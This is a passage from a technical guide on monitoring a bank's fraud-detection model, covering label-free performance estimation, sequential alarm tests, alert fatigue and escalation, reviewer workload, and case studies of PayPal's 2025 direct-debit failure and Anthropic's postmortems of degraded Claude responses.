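The second step uses a later month because a model makes unusually few mistakes on the payments it trained on. By the third month, customers and thieves have had time to change their behavior, so the errors are more like those the fraud model will make in future. The second model doesn't have to run in real time, so it can be larger and slower than the fraud model.

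PRODEM raises an alert in any of these cases:

- The value of detected fraud, as a share of all fraud, falls below 0.75 times its baseline.
- The number of false alarms per caught fraud rises above 1.25 times its baseline.
- The number of false alarms rises above 1.25 times its baseline.

The example bank normally has 1,500 false alarms and 1,000 caught frauds a day, or 1.5 false alarms per caught fraud. The limits would be 1,875 false alarms a day and 1.875 per caught fraud. If precision fell to 25%, the bank would have 1,875 false alarms and 625 caught frauds a day. The number of false alarms would reach its limit without exceeding it, so it would not trigger an alert. The ratio would rise to 3.0, far above its limit, but PRODEM could raise that alert only if the second model recognised the new errors.

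Counting predicted errors can also be less accurate than adding up probabilities. If 10,000 unflagged payments each have a 5% chance of being fraud, they should contain about 500 missed frauds. With a limit of 50%, PRODEM would count none. Engineers therefore have to adjust the limit on old data until the counts match the actual number of errors, and the adjusted limit may not stay accurate.

### What PRODEM detected

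Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two private datasets from a payment network, each covering nine months at a large card issuer. One has more than three million transactions a month, and 0.42% of the approved ones are fraudulent. The other has about five million active accounts a month, of which 0.91% are positive cases. They used the last six months of each dataset for testing. The next table shows the test month in which each method first detected a decline.

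| Method | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on the 20 most important features | 6 | 6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of changed inputs | 6 | 5 |
| Fraud model's confidence | 6 | 5 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of the fraud model's scores | 5 | 5 |
| PRODEM | 4 | 4 |

PRODEM was a month ahead of the best alternative on both datasets. It also predicted individual errors better. On the transactions, 66% of the errors it predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors, compared with 51% and 48% for the best alternative. False predictions and missed errors partly cancel out when PRODEM adds up the errors it predicts, which makes its individual mistakes less of a problem.

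The changes from the first test month to the sixth were as follows.

| Change | Estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Detected fraud value, transactions | −34.1% | −55.6% |
| Detected fraud value, accounts | −51.3% | −32.4% |
| False alarms, transactions | +170% | +201% |
| False alarms, accounts | +144% | +173% |

PRODEM predicted the direction of change correctly every time. Its estimates for false alarms were fairly close, but it greatly underestimated the loss in the value of fraud detected on one dataset and overestimated it on the other.

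The figures for detected value have a more basic problem, because the printed formula needs true labels that a bank wouldn't have yet. It divides the value of fraud that PRODEM estimates the model caught by the total value of fraud, which is calculated from those labels. Sethi and colleagues may have used an estimated total in practice, but the paper doesn't give one. The formulas for false alarms don't have this problem.

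The claim of early detection is also weaker than it looks. Because results are monthly, a method that just crosses its limit in one month appears a whole month earlier than one that just misses it. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate, and since both datasets contain a severe decline, the test can't show how often PRODEM would raise an alert about a healthy model. That rate matters because a more sensitive monitor will usually raise alerts earlier.

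The comparison may not have been fair to the other methods. With three million transactions in each window, a KS test at the stated 1% level should detect a shift of about 0.13 percentage points in a feature's distribution. Some of the 20 features almost certainly shifted that much in the first month, but the test supposedly detected nothing until the sixth. Sethi and colleagues don't explain how they determined the month of detection from the test's results. They also gave frauds extra weight when training the fraud model, which distorts the scores that two of the other methods rely on. They didn't compare PRODEM with calibrated performance estimation.

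Because the data are private, outsiders can't settle these questions. The results are still decent evidence that a second model can track a large rise in false alarms without new labels, at least when the inputs change too. They don't support using PRODEM to measure lost fraud value or relying on it for a month's warning. A bank could treat a PRODEM alert as a reason to investigate and collect labels faster.

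### Tests that allow constant checking

A monitor that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year, because the 5% risk applies to each check separately. *Sequential tests* control the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the bank checks.

One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose the bank will tolerate a precision of 37%, so up to 63% of flagged payments may be genuine. It starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the true share is higher. For every genuine payment that reviewers find, it multiplies its money by 1.185, and for every fraud by 0.685. If exactly 63% are genuine, the average multiplier is

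0.63 × 1.185 + 0.37 × 0.685 = 1

so the bank can't expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching €100 is at most 1 in 100, even if the bank goes on betting for years. If precision falls to 25%, its money grows by about 3.3% with a typical verdict and reaches €100 after about 140 verdicts, well within a day.

If precision fell only to 35%, these bets would usually lose money, and the bank would need smaller bets to detect the decline. The guarantee requires the chance of a genuine payment to be at most 63% on every bet, given all the earlier verdicts. A week with little fraud could therefore set off an alarm even if precision was acceptable over the whole year.

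Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed sequential tests of whether a model's error has risen by more than a tolerable amount. The tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period and ignore harmless drift. They need labels, but can work with labels that arrive late or cover only some cases.

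*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces the true errors with errors predicted by a second model, much as PRODEM does. This removes the wait for labels, but the test is only as reliable as the predictions. If the second model doesn't recognise a new type of error, the test can't detect it, however careful the statistics.

A 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues tries to separate harmless from harmful drift by adapting to mild covariate drift and raising an alarm for concept drift or extreme covariate drift. Solozobov (2026), who describes the method in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, argues that even this method can detect concept drift only if the drift leaves some visible trace in the data.

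### Grading the evidence as labels age

Solozobov's own proposal is a score for how far a bank can rely on its evidence about a model while it waits for labels. The score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- C, completeness: the share of recent decisions with confirmed outcomes
- F, freshness: e^(−0.02t), where t is the age of the latest labels in days
- R, reliability: how well the model performs
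- P, representativeness: how closely current inputs resemble the earlier ones

For fraud detection, he calculates

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

where A is 1 unless completeness or reliability falls below a minimum, in which case it reduces the whole score. A score of 0.8 or more means the evidence is sufficient, and a score below 0.5 means it is insufficient.

Solozobov tried this on the card payments that Ozechi used, divided into six 30-day periods. After 30 days without added drift, the four quantities were 0.88, 0.55, 0.18 and 0.65, giving a score of 0.52. After 60 days the score had fallen to 0.41, so evidence can become insufficient just by getting old.

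That calculation used the true labels for reliability. He also calculated a version without them, based on changes in the inputs, the scores and the model's uncertainty. It was more optimistic, at 0.75 after 30 days. When he added noise to three features, whether or not he also changed some labels, this version was at least 0.05 lower in all five later periods than in the same periods without the noise. A bank can't make that comparison, because it has no unaltered copy of its payments.

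The cut-offs aren't well justified either. Solozobov's simple fraud model had a reliability of only 0.18 in the first test period. Even with complete, fresh labels and unchanged inputs, it would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.75, so its evidence could never count as sufficient. He acknowledges that he chose the weights by judgement and hasn't tested what a bank should do at each level.

The idea is useful even without the formula. If the example bank estimates its recall at 50%, it should report that figure with the date when labels last confirmed the calibration. An estimate checked against labels for payments from six weeks ago deserves more trust than one last checked in the spring.

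### What no label-free method can detect

In another test, Solozobov changed a growing share of fraud labels to "genuine" and left the features alone. By the last period, the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%. The version of his score that used labels dropped to 0.008, while the label-free version stayed at 0.294, the same as without the relabeling. The label-free version could not detect the change in any of the five periods, because nothing it measures had changed.

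The same is true of every method that doesn't use new labels. Suppose two days at the example bank have the same mix of payments, but 40% of the flagged payments are fraud on one day and 25% on the other. The fraud model's scores are the same on both days, and so are the predictions of a second model that receives the same features. Any alarm calculated from these numbers is therefore equally likely to go off on either day. If the bank sets it to go off on 1% of healthy days, it will also go off on only 1% of bad days.

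Białek and colleagues note that performance can't be estimated without labels unless one assumes something about the kind of drift. A more powerful model or data from more payments can't remove the need for such an assumption. PAPE assumes that the risk of each kind of payment is unchanged, and PRODEM's second model assumes that the errors it learned from are still typical.

Solozobov discusses two proposals for overcoming the limit. One tracks how many cases lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, and the other tracks how often two classifiers disagree. Both can detect concept drift that also changes the inputs, but not thieves who make their payments look just like those of honest customers.

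The bank needs labels to tell the two days apart, but it may not need many. About 140 verdicts were enough in the betting example. The bank still needs early disputes or random checks to learn about missed frauds.

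## Deciding which signals should alert which people

The example bank flags payments that score above 0.25 because that threshold produces about 2,500 cases a day, as many as its reviewers can check. Engineers can find such a threshold by sorting a normal day's million scores from highest to lowest and reading off the 2,500th. But a threshold that exactly fills the reviewers' time leaves them no chance to catch up after a busy day. If 2,600 cases arrive on Monday, 100 of them wait until a day with fewer than 2,500. The bank would do better to aim for about 2,400 cases a day.

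### When 5,000 cases meet 2,500 checks

Suppose an attack doubles the number of flagged payments to 5,000 a day for five days, after which it returns to 2,500.

| End of day | New cases | Checks | Cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |

The attack ends on day 5, but the backlog doesn't shrink. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, every customer whose payment the bank holds from then on waits five days. At 40% precision, 7,500 of the 12,500 waiting cases are honest purchases. Even if the bank cut new cases to 2,000 a day, it would need 25 days to clear the backlog.

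The bank could raise the threshold when the queue passes a limit, but the payments it stopped flagging would go through, including some frauds. It could instead automatically request extra verification for the lower-scoring half of the cases and keep the reviewers for the rest.

Working hours matter as much as headcount. If cases arrive evenly around the clock and all 25 reviewers work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., about 1,667 cases are waiting each morning and the average case waits eight hours, even though the team checks as many cases a day as arrive.

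*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates the review of suspicious transfers in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a transfer not reviewed by then goes through and cannot be reversed. With one fixed rule for flagging transfers, 52% of alerts expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling the same number of working hours to match when alerts arrived reduced this to 2%.

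Zeimarani and colleagues also compared a fixed rule, which blocks the highest-scoring transfers outright, with a rule that accounts for the length of the queue. The fixed rule did better with a full team but lost its advantage when they halved the team. A bank that tests its rules at full strength may therefore choose the wrong one for August, when half of its reviewers are on holiday. These results come from a simulator that they calibrated partly to central bank statistics, but they assumed how accurate the simulated analysts were.

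### Which cases to check first

When reviewers can't check everything, the order matters. The simplest order is by score. Another is by the money at risk:

expected loss = probability of fraud × amount

| Payment | Amount | Score | Expected loss | Place by score | Place by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | €30 | 0.90 | €27 | 1st | 3rd |
| Camera | €420 | 0.46 | €193 | 2nd | 2nd |
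| Airline tickets | €2,000 | 0.30 | €600 | 3rd | 1st |

Ranking payments by score finds the most frauds per check, while ranking them by expected loss protects the most money if the scores are calibrated. But ranking by expected loss neglects small payments, which thieves use to test stolen cards. A thief who buys a €30 gift card may later spend up to the card's credit limit, so the bank could calculate expected loss from the credit left on the card instead of the payment amount.

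Changing the order in which reviewers check payments can also set off a false alert about the model. If the bank switches to ranking by expected loss while there is a backlog, reviewers will see larger payments with lower scores, and the precision of their checks will fall even though the model is the same. The log therefore needs a version number for the ranking rule, as it has for the threshold.

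A third approach considers who will check each case. Suppose a bank has 100 electronics cases and 100 travel cases, with 40 frauds in each group. Ana recognises 95% of electronics frauds and 90% of travel frauds, while Ben recognises 90% and 60%. Ana is better at both, but each reviewer can check only 100 cases.

| Assignment | Frauds Ana catches | Frauds Ben catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes electronics, Ben takes travel | 38 | 24 | 62 |
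| Ana takes travel, Ben takes electronics | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Ana should take the travel cases, although she is slightly better at electronics, because Ben is so much worse at travel.

Research on *learning to defer* automates such choices. A program learns which cases to leave to the model and which to pass to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, most of whom work at Feedzai, present a system with three parts:

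1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraud.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each reviewer would judge the case correctly. It learns from past verdicts and needs only one reviewer's verdict per case.
3. An optimiser assigns all the cases together to minimise the cost of mistakes, without giving any reviewer more cases than they can handle.

In tests with teams of nine analysts, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep. It would then be weakest on the cases meant for people, and it would have to handle those if half the team were ill.

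However, all nine analysts were computer programs. Real reviewers tire, learn from each other and change jobs, so the 8.4% is only a rough guide to what a bank would gain. The second model could also be hard to train at a bank. Disputes usually reveal frauds that reviewers wrongly released, but the bank learns that a reviewer blocked a legitimate payment only if the customer complains.

### How often reviewers are wrong

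There is little public evidence about the errors of real fraud reviewers. Alves and colleagues used artificial analysts because they found no large public dataset in which several people judge the cases, and creating one would be expensive. For the same reason, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) pairs fraud alerts with verdicts from 50 artificial analysts given different biases. Researchers can use these datasets to test methods for assigning cases, but not to measure how often people miss fraud or how much they defer to a score.

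A bank can itself measure both by adding old cases with confirmed answers to each reviewer's queue. The payments are no longer live, so a wrong verdict affects no customer. If two of every 100 cases are old frauds, and the team judges 50 of them a day, it will judge 1,000 in 20 working days. At a true error rate of 5%, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points for the whole team. It would be 3.4 points for one reviewer with 40 such cases, and that is too large to rank reviewers by.

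To measure how much reviewers defer to the model's score, the bank can give them similar cases of old fraud, showing a high score to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and a low score to the rest. If they wrongly release 3% of the 500 high-scoring cases and 10% of the 500 low-scoring ones, the gap is more than four times its standard error. That would mean the reviewers' decisions partly repeat the model's score. The test uses 2% of the team's time, and reviewers should know about it.

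### Why most model alerts can be false

Model alerts are rarer, but false ones can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the bank runs 50 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. That gives 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a day, or one every two days. Real faults occur once a month, and the checks catch 90% of them.

The bank could instead send an alert only after a check breaches its limit two days in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The checks would still catch about 80% of faults (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

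| In 30 days | Alert after one breach | Alert after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 15 | 0.15 |
| Real faults caught | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9 / 15.9 = 5.7% | 0.8 / 0.95 = 84% |
| Work per real fault caught, at two hours an alert | 35 hours | 2.4 hours |

With the first rule, the model owner investigates about 17 false alarms for every real fault. After a few months, she may reasonably guess that the next alert is false too and put off checking it. This loss of attention is called *alert fatigue*. Leest and colleagues list it among three main problems that practitioners report in interviews and case studies, and attribute it to badly chosen limits and statistical tests that react to harmless changes. The engineers at Meta who silenced their data alerts had the same problem.

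Leest and colleagues also found that engineers often set limits by individual judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. When the engineer leaves, no one knows why the limit is 10% or whether it is safe to raise it. The bank should store with each limit the reason for it and how many real and false alarms it has produced.

### When false alarms come in runs

The 84% assumes that false alarms are independent from one day to the next, which they rarely are in practice. A cold week can keep people out of the shops on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and a check that uses a seven-day average shares six of its seven days with the previous day's check. If a false breach has a 50% chance of being followed by another the next day, the two-day rule lets through 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25 false alarms a day, or 7.5 a month, and fewer than 10% of alerts are real.

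The checks are also correlated. A public holiday may change the online share, the average amount and the mix of merchants, so one harmless cause can push 20 checks past their limits at once. The bank should combine breaches that start together into a single message. It can also count how often each check breached its limit on two consecutive days in the past year, and use that figure instead of one in 10,000.

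The two-breach rule also delays alerts. Suppose a fault makes the model miss 500 more frauds a day. Waiting for a second breach adds 500 missed frauds if checks run daily, but only about five if they run every 15 minutes. However, running 50 checks every 15 minutes makes 4,800 checks a day. Even with the two-breach rule and independent false alarms, that produces 4,800 × 0.0001 = 0.48 false alarms a day, so the bank would be back to about one every two days.

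Averaging two days' values can catch more faults than requiring a breach on each day. Suppose the daily values are independent and normally distributed, and a fault shifts them by enough for a single check to catch it 90% of the time. If the bank sets the limit on the two-day average to keep false alarms at one in 10,000, it catches 92% of such faults by the second day, compared with 81% if it requires two separate breaches. The Page–Hinkley test benefits in the same way from combining values over more days.

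None of this applies to faults that chance can't explain. If the model stops receiving payments altogether, the bank should send an alert at once.

### Severity levels and escalation

The harm done while an alert waits is a sensible basis for its deadline. The example bank's model catches 1,000 frauds a day, or about 42 an hour. If it stopped completely, a 15-minute delay would let through about ten frauds, and a night of ten hours more than 400. A fall in precision from 40% to 37% costs 75 frauds a day, or about 30 in the same night, which hardly justifies waking anyone. The bank might use these levels:

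| Level | Example | Told first | Answer due | Told next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | No scores for five minutes | Engineer on call, by phone at any hour | 15 minutes | Second engineer, then the head of payments 15 minutes later |
| High | More than 3,000 or fewer than 2,000 cases expected today; sudden blanks in an important field | Model owner, by phone from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m.; engineer on call at night | 1 hour | Deputy, then the head of fraud an hour later |
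| Normal | Page–Hinkley alarm on precision; corrected recall down by three points | Model owner, by a task in her work queue | Next working day | Her manager, after two working days |
| Record only | A small shift in one feature | Nobody; the dashboard keeps it | None | Nobody |

Alerts should go to a named person on a rota, because each reader of a shared mailbox can assume that another has dealt with the message. If that person doesn't respond by a deadline, the software should automatically alert the next one. High alerts about the number of cases should also go to the reviewers' manager, who can change shifts.

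Whoever answers an alert accepts responsibility for it but may not have fixed the fault, so a critical alert needs a second deadline, perhaps an hour, for a first report. The alert should stay open until someone records what they found. Metro Bank's risk board stopped tracking staff concerns about rejected transactions when the employee responsible for following them up changed teams.

arc42, which publishes templates for documenting software, offers an example specification for monitoring a fraud model. It requires an alert within 60 minutes of the first breach if the PSI of the scores is at least 0.20 in two successive 15-minute windows. It also creates a task for a fraud analyst within one working day if recall falls by three percentage points or the false-positive rate rises by half a point. If monitoring data are missing for more than 30 minutes, the system sends a high-priority alert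 and marks the state of the model as unknown. That last rule is worth copying, since a dashboard that keeps its last green light after the monitor has crashed is worse than a blank one.

But the specification's limits would suit the example bank badly. Its false-positive rate, the share of genuine payments that it flags, is 1,500 / 998,000, or 0.15%. A rise of half a percentage point would mean almost 5,000 more false alarms a day, so before anyone had to act, reviewers would be receiving three times as many cases as they can check. Even if the number of flagged payments doubled, the PSI would be only 0.0017. The specification is an illustration, and a bank that adopts one like it has to recalculate the limits from its own volumes.

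### A useless alert and a useful one

Take the earlier fault in which shop payments reached the model marked as online. A typical monitor might send this:

> WARNING: drift detected. Model: fraud-prod. Feature 17: PSI 0.196, limit 0.10.

The recipient has to find out what feature 17 is, when it changed, whether customers are affected and whether anyone else is already dealing with it. Until then she can't tell whether to stop her meeting. The bank could send this instead:

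For example, a high-priority alert goes to the fraud model's owner on duty when shop payments may be reaching the model marked as online. Two checks in a row, at 10:15 and 10:30 UTC on Tuesday 12 May 2026, found that 40% of payments since 10:05 were recorded as online, compared with the usual 19% to 21% on a Tuesday at that hour. The entry-method field is blank in 20% of raw records, up from less than 0.1%, and all the blanks come from terminals with software version 8.2, which went live at 10:00. Model M14, feature code F62 and threshold H9 have not changed. It is not yet known whether purchases from online merchants have also risen. Reviewers have received 95 cases in the past half-hour instead of the usual 52, and at this rate they will run out of time at about 3 p.m. The owner's first step is to compare ten affected payments with the merchants' own records, using the attached links and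 instructions. If she does not answer by 11:30 UTC, the alert goes to her deputy.

The title describes the cause as probable because an alert that states the wrong cause with certainty can waste more time than one that gives no cause. The line about what isn't known matters for the same reason.

Most of this information is already in the log and the release records, so software can fill it in. arc42's specification requires some of it in each drift alert, which must rank merchant categories, countries and payment methods by how much they have shifted, name those above the limit and record the model version. A monitor could also attach the age of the stored features, the pipeline's error logs and the marketing calendar, which would have helped the engineer in the website example from Leest and colleagues.

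A message this long suits an alert that someone will read at a desk, but an alert that someone will read on a phone at night should start with the title, the effect and the deadline.

### Testing the alarm path

An alert can fail even when the monitor works correctly. The phone number may belong to someone who has left, or a filter may move the message out of the inbox. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that software now largely automates the detection and reporting of problems, while people still do much of the investigation and response. The review also stresses clear responsibilities and escalation procedures. A test of the monitor alone would not check whether an alert reaches the right person or what happens afterward.

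The bank can test the whole path by planting a fault. An engineer copies the live payments to a separate version of the monitoring system and blanks the entry method in 20% of the copies. The live model still receives the correct data, so no customer is affected. The engineer then records each step:

| Step | Time since the fault began (invented) |
|---|---|
| First breach | 10 minutes |
| Alert sent, after a second breach | 25 minutes |
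| Model owner answers | 70 minutes |
| She identifies the blank field | 95 minutes |
| She decides what to do | 120 minutes |

In this drill, people account for 95 of the 120 minutes. Checking the data every five minutes instead of every 15 would save at most 20 minutes, while an alert that reached her phone immediately might save 40.

The size of the planted fault should vary too. If the monitor catches faults planted in 20% and 5% of records but misses one planted in 1%, the bank learns roughly how small a fault its checks can detect. Some drills should take place at night or on a holiday, when the rota is most likely to fail. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. The engineer running the drill should step in before anyone changes the live system, because somebody might otherwise roll back a healthy model.

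Monthly drills are enough to find a broken phone list, but they are only weak evidence of reliability. Even if the bank detected all 12 planted faults in a year, the chance of missing one could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Engineers also plant only faults they can imagine, so the bank may depend on someone outside it to notice the others.

### PayPal's direct debits in August 2025

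On Monday 25 August 2025, German banks stopped a large number of payments to PayPal, which often collects money from customers' bank accounts in Germany by direct debit. Much of the coverage relied on anonymous sources, so it helps to separate their claims from what organisations have said publicly.

In a newsletter to investors, PayPal (2025) said "a coding error in a system update" had briefly disrupted payments for less than 5% of its customers in Germany. The savings banks' association said unauthorised direct debits from PayPal had a "significant impact" on payments throughout Europe, particularly in Germany (Business Recorder, *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*). The German Banking Industry Committee, which represents the country's banks, confirmed that banks noticed irregularities on the Monday and responded individually (TechRadar, *PayPal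 glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*).

The fault also slowed growth in PayPal's transaction margin, the revenue left after the costs of processing payments. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief, Jamie Miller, put the drag at 1.5 percentage points and attributed it largely to provisions for transaction losses.

The best-known details are less certain. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported, without identifying its sources, that PayPal's fraud filter had wholly or largely failed late the previous week, that PayPal had sent unchecked debits to banks, and that banks had blocked more than €10 billion. An anonymous banker told Reuters that the figure was somewhere from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. heise online's *Paypal disruptions* later noted that the €10 billion figure had been neither confirmed nor denied.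 PayPal's newsletter does not mention a fraud filter. The loss provisions fit the newspaper's account, but they might also cover honest purchases for which PayPal paid the shop and then could not collect from the customer.

There is also no public evidence that the filter used machine learning, or that PayPal's own monitors missed the fault. PayPal told reporters that it had "quickly identified the cause" but did not say when. A notice on its help page dated the interruption to the weekend, but banks were still receiving suspicious debits on Monday. Even if an alert went off inside PayPal, nobody stopped those debits before they reached the banks.

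If the newspaper's account is right, PayPal could have detected the fault by comparing the number of debits it sent with the number its filter had checked. A second signal was the banks' refusal of payments, a kind of complaint that a program can count.

The banks' response shows that emergency measures can be blunt. Some banks stopped every PayPal payment, legitimate or not, and their staff then had to process part of the backlog by hand, according to heise online's *Paypal*. Shops had to wait for their money, and PayPal later gave each affected customer €10, which heise online estimated could cost up to €15 million.

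### Anthropic's degraded responses

Users also noticed first when Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, began to give worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is unusually detailed about why the company took weeks to find the causes. There were three, and all were faults in the software that runs the model:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
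- On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers made several models occasionally produce unlikely words, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed an error in a compiler, a program that translates code for the processor. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

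Anthropic's tests had missed the problem. The company explains that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not reveal the mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

The clearest missed signal came on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers and complaints rose sharply the same day. Anthropic knew about both but did not connect them immediately because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

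A rough calculation shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.07%, a change nobody would notice. If 16% are degraded, it rises to 2.4%. If Anthropic could have separated the complaints by type of server, it would have seen a rate of 10% on the wrong servers and 1% on the right ones from the first day. The fault also affected some users far more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

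Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on its live systems, and with better tools for investigating feedback. Similar problems nevertheless occurred the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. The company again began by investigating users' reports, and its evaluations and its own staff's use of the tool did not initially reproduce the problems. One change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Another, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

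The remaining change was deliberate. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, then reversed the decision after users objected. No monitor could have identified the reduction as a fault, because the software was working as intended.

Anthropic says specific examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company has little reason to exaggerate how much it depended on outsiders.

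### Complaints as a monitored signal

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, classifies reliance on user feedback as manual monitoring, along with engineers' periodic inspections. The example bank can automate its monitoring of complaints by treating them like any other daily figure, with a baseline, a limit and an owner.

Suppose 10% of the 1,500 honest customers whose payments the bank holds each day call to complain. The bank would then expect 150 calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 12 if customers call independently, so an alert limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 187. The bank already counts its held payments, so it would often learn nothing new from a rise in calls. A rise is more useful when every other monitor is normal. For example, the reviewers may have started to release payments more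 slowly, or a shop's software may be declining cards before the bank receives the payment.

To make complaints useful for finding a cause, call-centre staff should record the transaction identifier and choose the problem from a short list, such as "payment held", "payment refused" and "I didn't make this payment". A program can then match each complaint to its log record and compare complaint rates between model versions, servers, merchants and terminals. It can also plot release times on the same chart as the complaint rates, which would have helped Anthropic on 29 August. Matching by identifier also lets an engineer study the affected payments without reading everyone else's.

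Complaints from other companies should reach engineers faster than complaints from customers. A single call from a bank that has refused thousands of payments is stronger evidence than 100 calls from customers, so it should go to the engineer on call as a critical alert instead of waiting in the call centre's queue. The example bank could also count the payments its partners refuse each hour, so that it doesn't have to wait for the call.

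Customer complaints have serious weaknesses as a signal. Many customers never complain, and those who do may not be typical. News coverage can also increase complaints after a fault is over. When *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in *Fortune* on 14 April, Anthropic had already undone two of the three changes and had not yet made the third. A company judging its repairs by the number of complaints that week could have concluded that they had failed.

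A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor measure of how bad a fault is. At the example bank, the rise would count as a high alert, and the model owner would have an hour to answer it.

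## Finding the cause of an alert and choosing a response

Suppose the example bank's model owner gets a high alert at 11:00 UTC on Wednesday 9 September 2026. The model has flagged about 500 payments since 08:00, instead of the usual 310 or so. At that rate it would flag 4,000 for the day instead of 2,500. Reviewers are finding fraud in 25% of cases, down from 40%. She may have to act before she is sure of the cause, so she should start with the quickest checks that rule out the most causes.

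1. Confirm that the alert is real. A monitor that counts some cases twice would raise the same alert, so she compares its count with the number of cases in the reviewers' queue. Both are about 500.
2. Rule out data faults. The bank's automatic checks have found nothing wrong, but when she looks at the raw data, she sees that one field has been empty for every online payment since 08:00. It comes from a supplier that recognises customers' phones and computers, and it records whether the customer has used the device before. The bank's software treats an empty field as a new device.
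3. Look for a recent release. Nobody at the bank has changed anything since Monday, but the supplier installed new software at 08:00 and renamed the field.
4. Locate the affected segment. Online payments account for the whole increase.
5. Read a sample of cases. She opens 20 flagged online payments, and about half come from customers using the same phone as last month.
6. Estimate the harm to customers, the reviewers' workload and the fraud that may get through.

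If the rest of the day is like the morning, the fourth step gives these figures:

| | Usual: flagged | Usual: frauds | Usual: precision | 9 September: flagged | 9 September: frauds | 9 September: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 1,600 | 650 | 41% | 3,100 | 650 | 21% |
| Shops | 900 | 350 | 39% | 900 | 350 | 39% |
| Total | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

(A few of the frauds that the model normally misses would probably cross the threshold too, but the example ignores them.)

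The reviewers can check 2,500 of the 4,000 payments. If they choose at random, they will find about 2,500 × 0.25 = 625 frauds instead of 1,000. The other 1,500 payments, about 375 fraudulent and 1,125 legitimate, will stay on hold overnight. If the bank instead releases unchecked payments at the end of the day, those 375 frauds will succeed. Checking the highest scores first would help less than usual, because the fault has raised the scores of legitimate payments.

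Finding a fault doesn't prove that it caused the alert. To test whether it did, the model owner can take Tuesday's logged payments, empty the device field and run them through the model again. If the model flags about 4,000, the empty field is enough to explain the increase. If it flags only 2,700, she should look for another cause as well.

Software can do some of the searching. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a method called Causal System Maps, in which engineers draw the model and its surroundings as a diagram of causes and effects. When something drifts, the software divides the change among the parts of the diagram to find the most likely source. It can only find causes that are in the diagram, so it would be little help here if the engineers had left out the supplier's software.

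For the fourth step, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for sizeable groups of cases in which performance has worsened unacceptably. It tests separately for changes in the inputs and changes in their relation to outcomes, because the two can harm different groups and need different corrections. The bank could apply such a method to reviewers' verdicts within a day, but for missed frauds it would have to wait for disputes.

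### What different causes look like

Four common causes leave different traces in the bank's figures. The numbers here are only illustrations.

| Cause | Flagged a day | Precision | Missing values | Affected segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken field | 4,000 | 25% | Far above normal | Payments that share a supplier, terminal type or server |
| Popular sale | 3,000 | 33% | Normal | One shop or product, with many long-standing customers |
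| Attack that the model catches | 3,500 | 57% | Normal | One merchant, country or batch of cards |
| Attack that the model misses | 2,500 | 40% | Normal | None visible until customers dispute payments |

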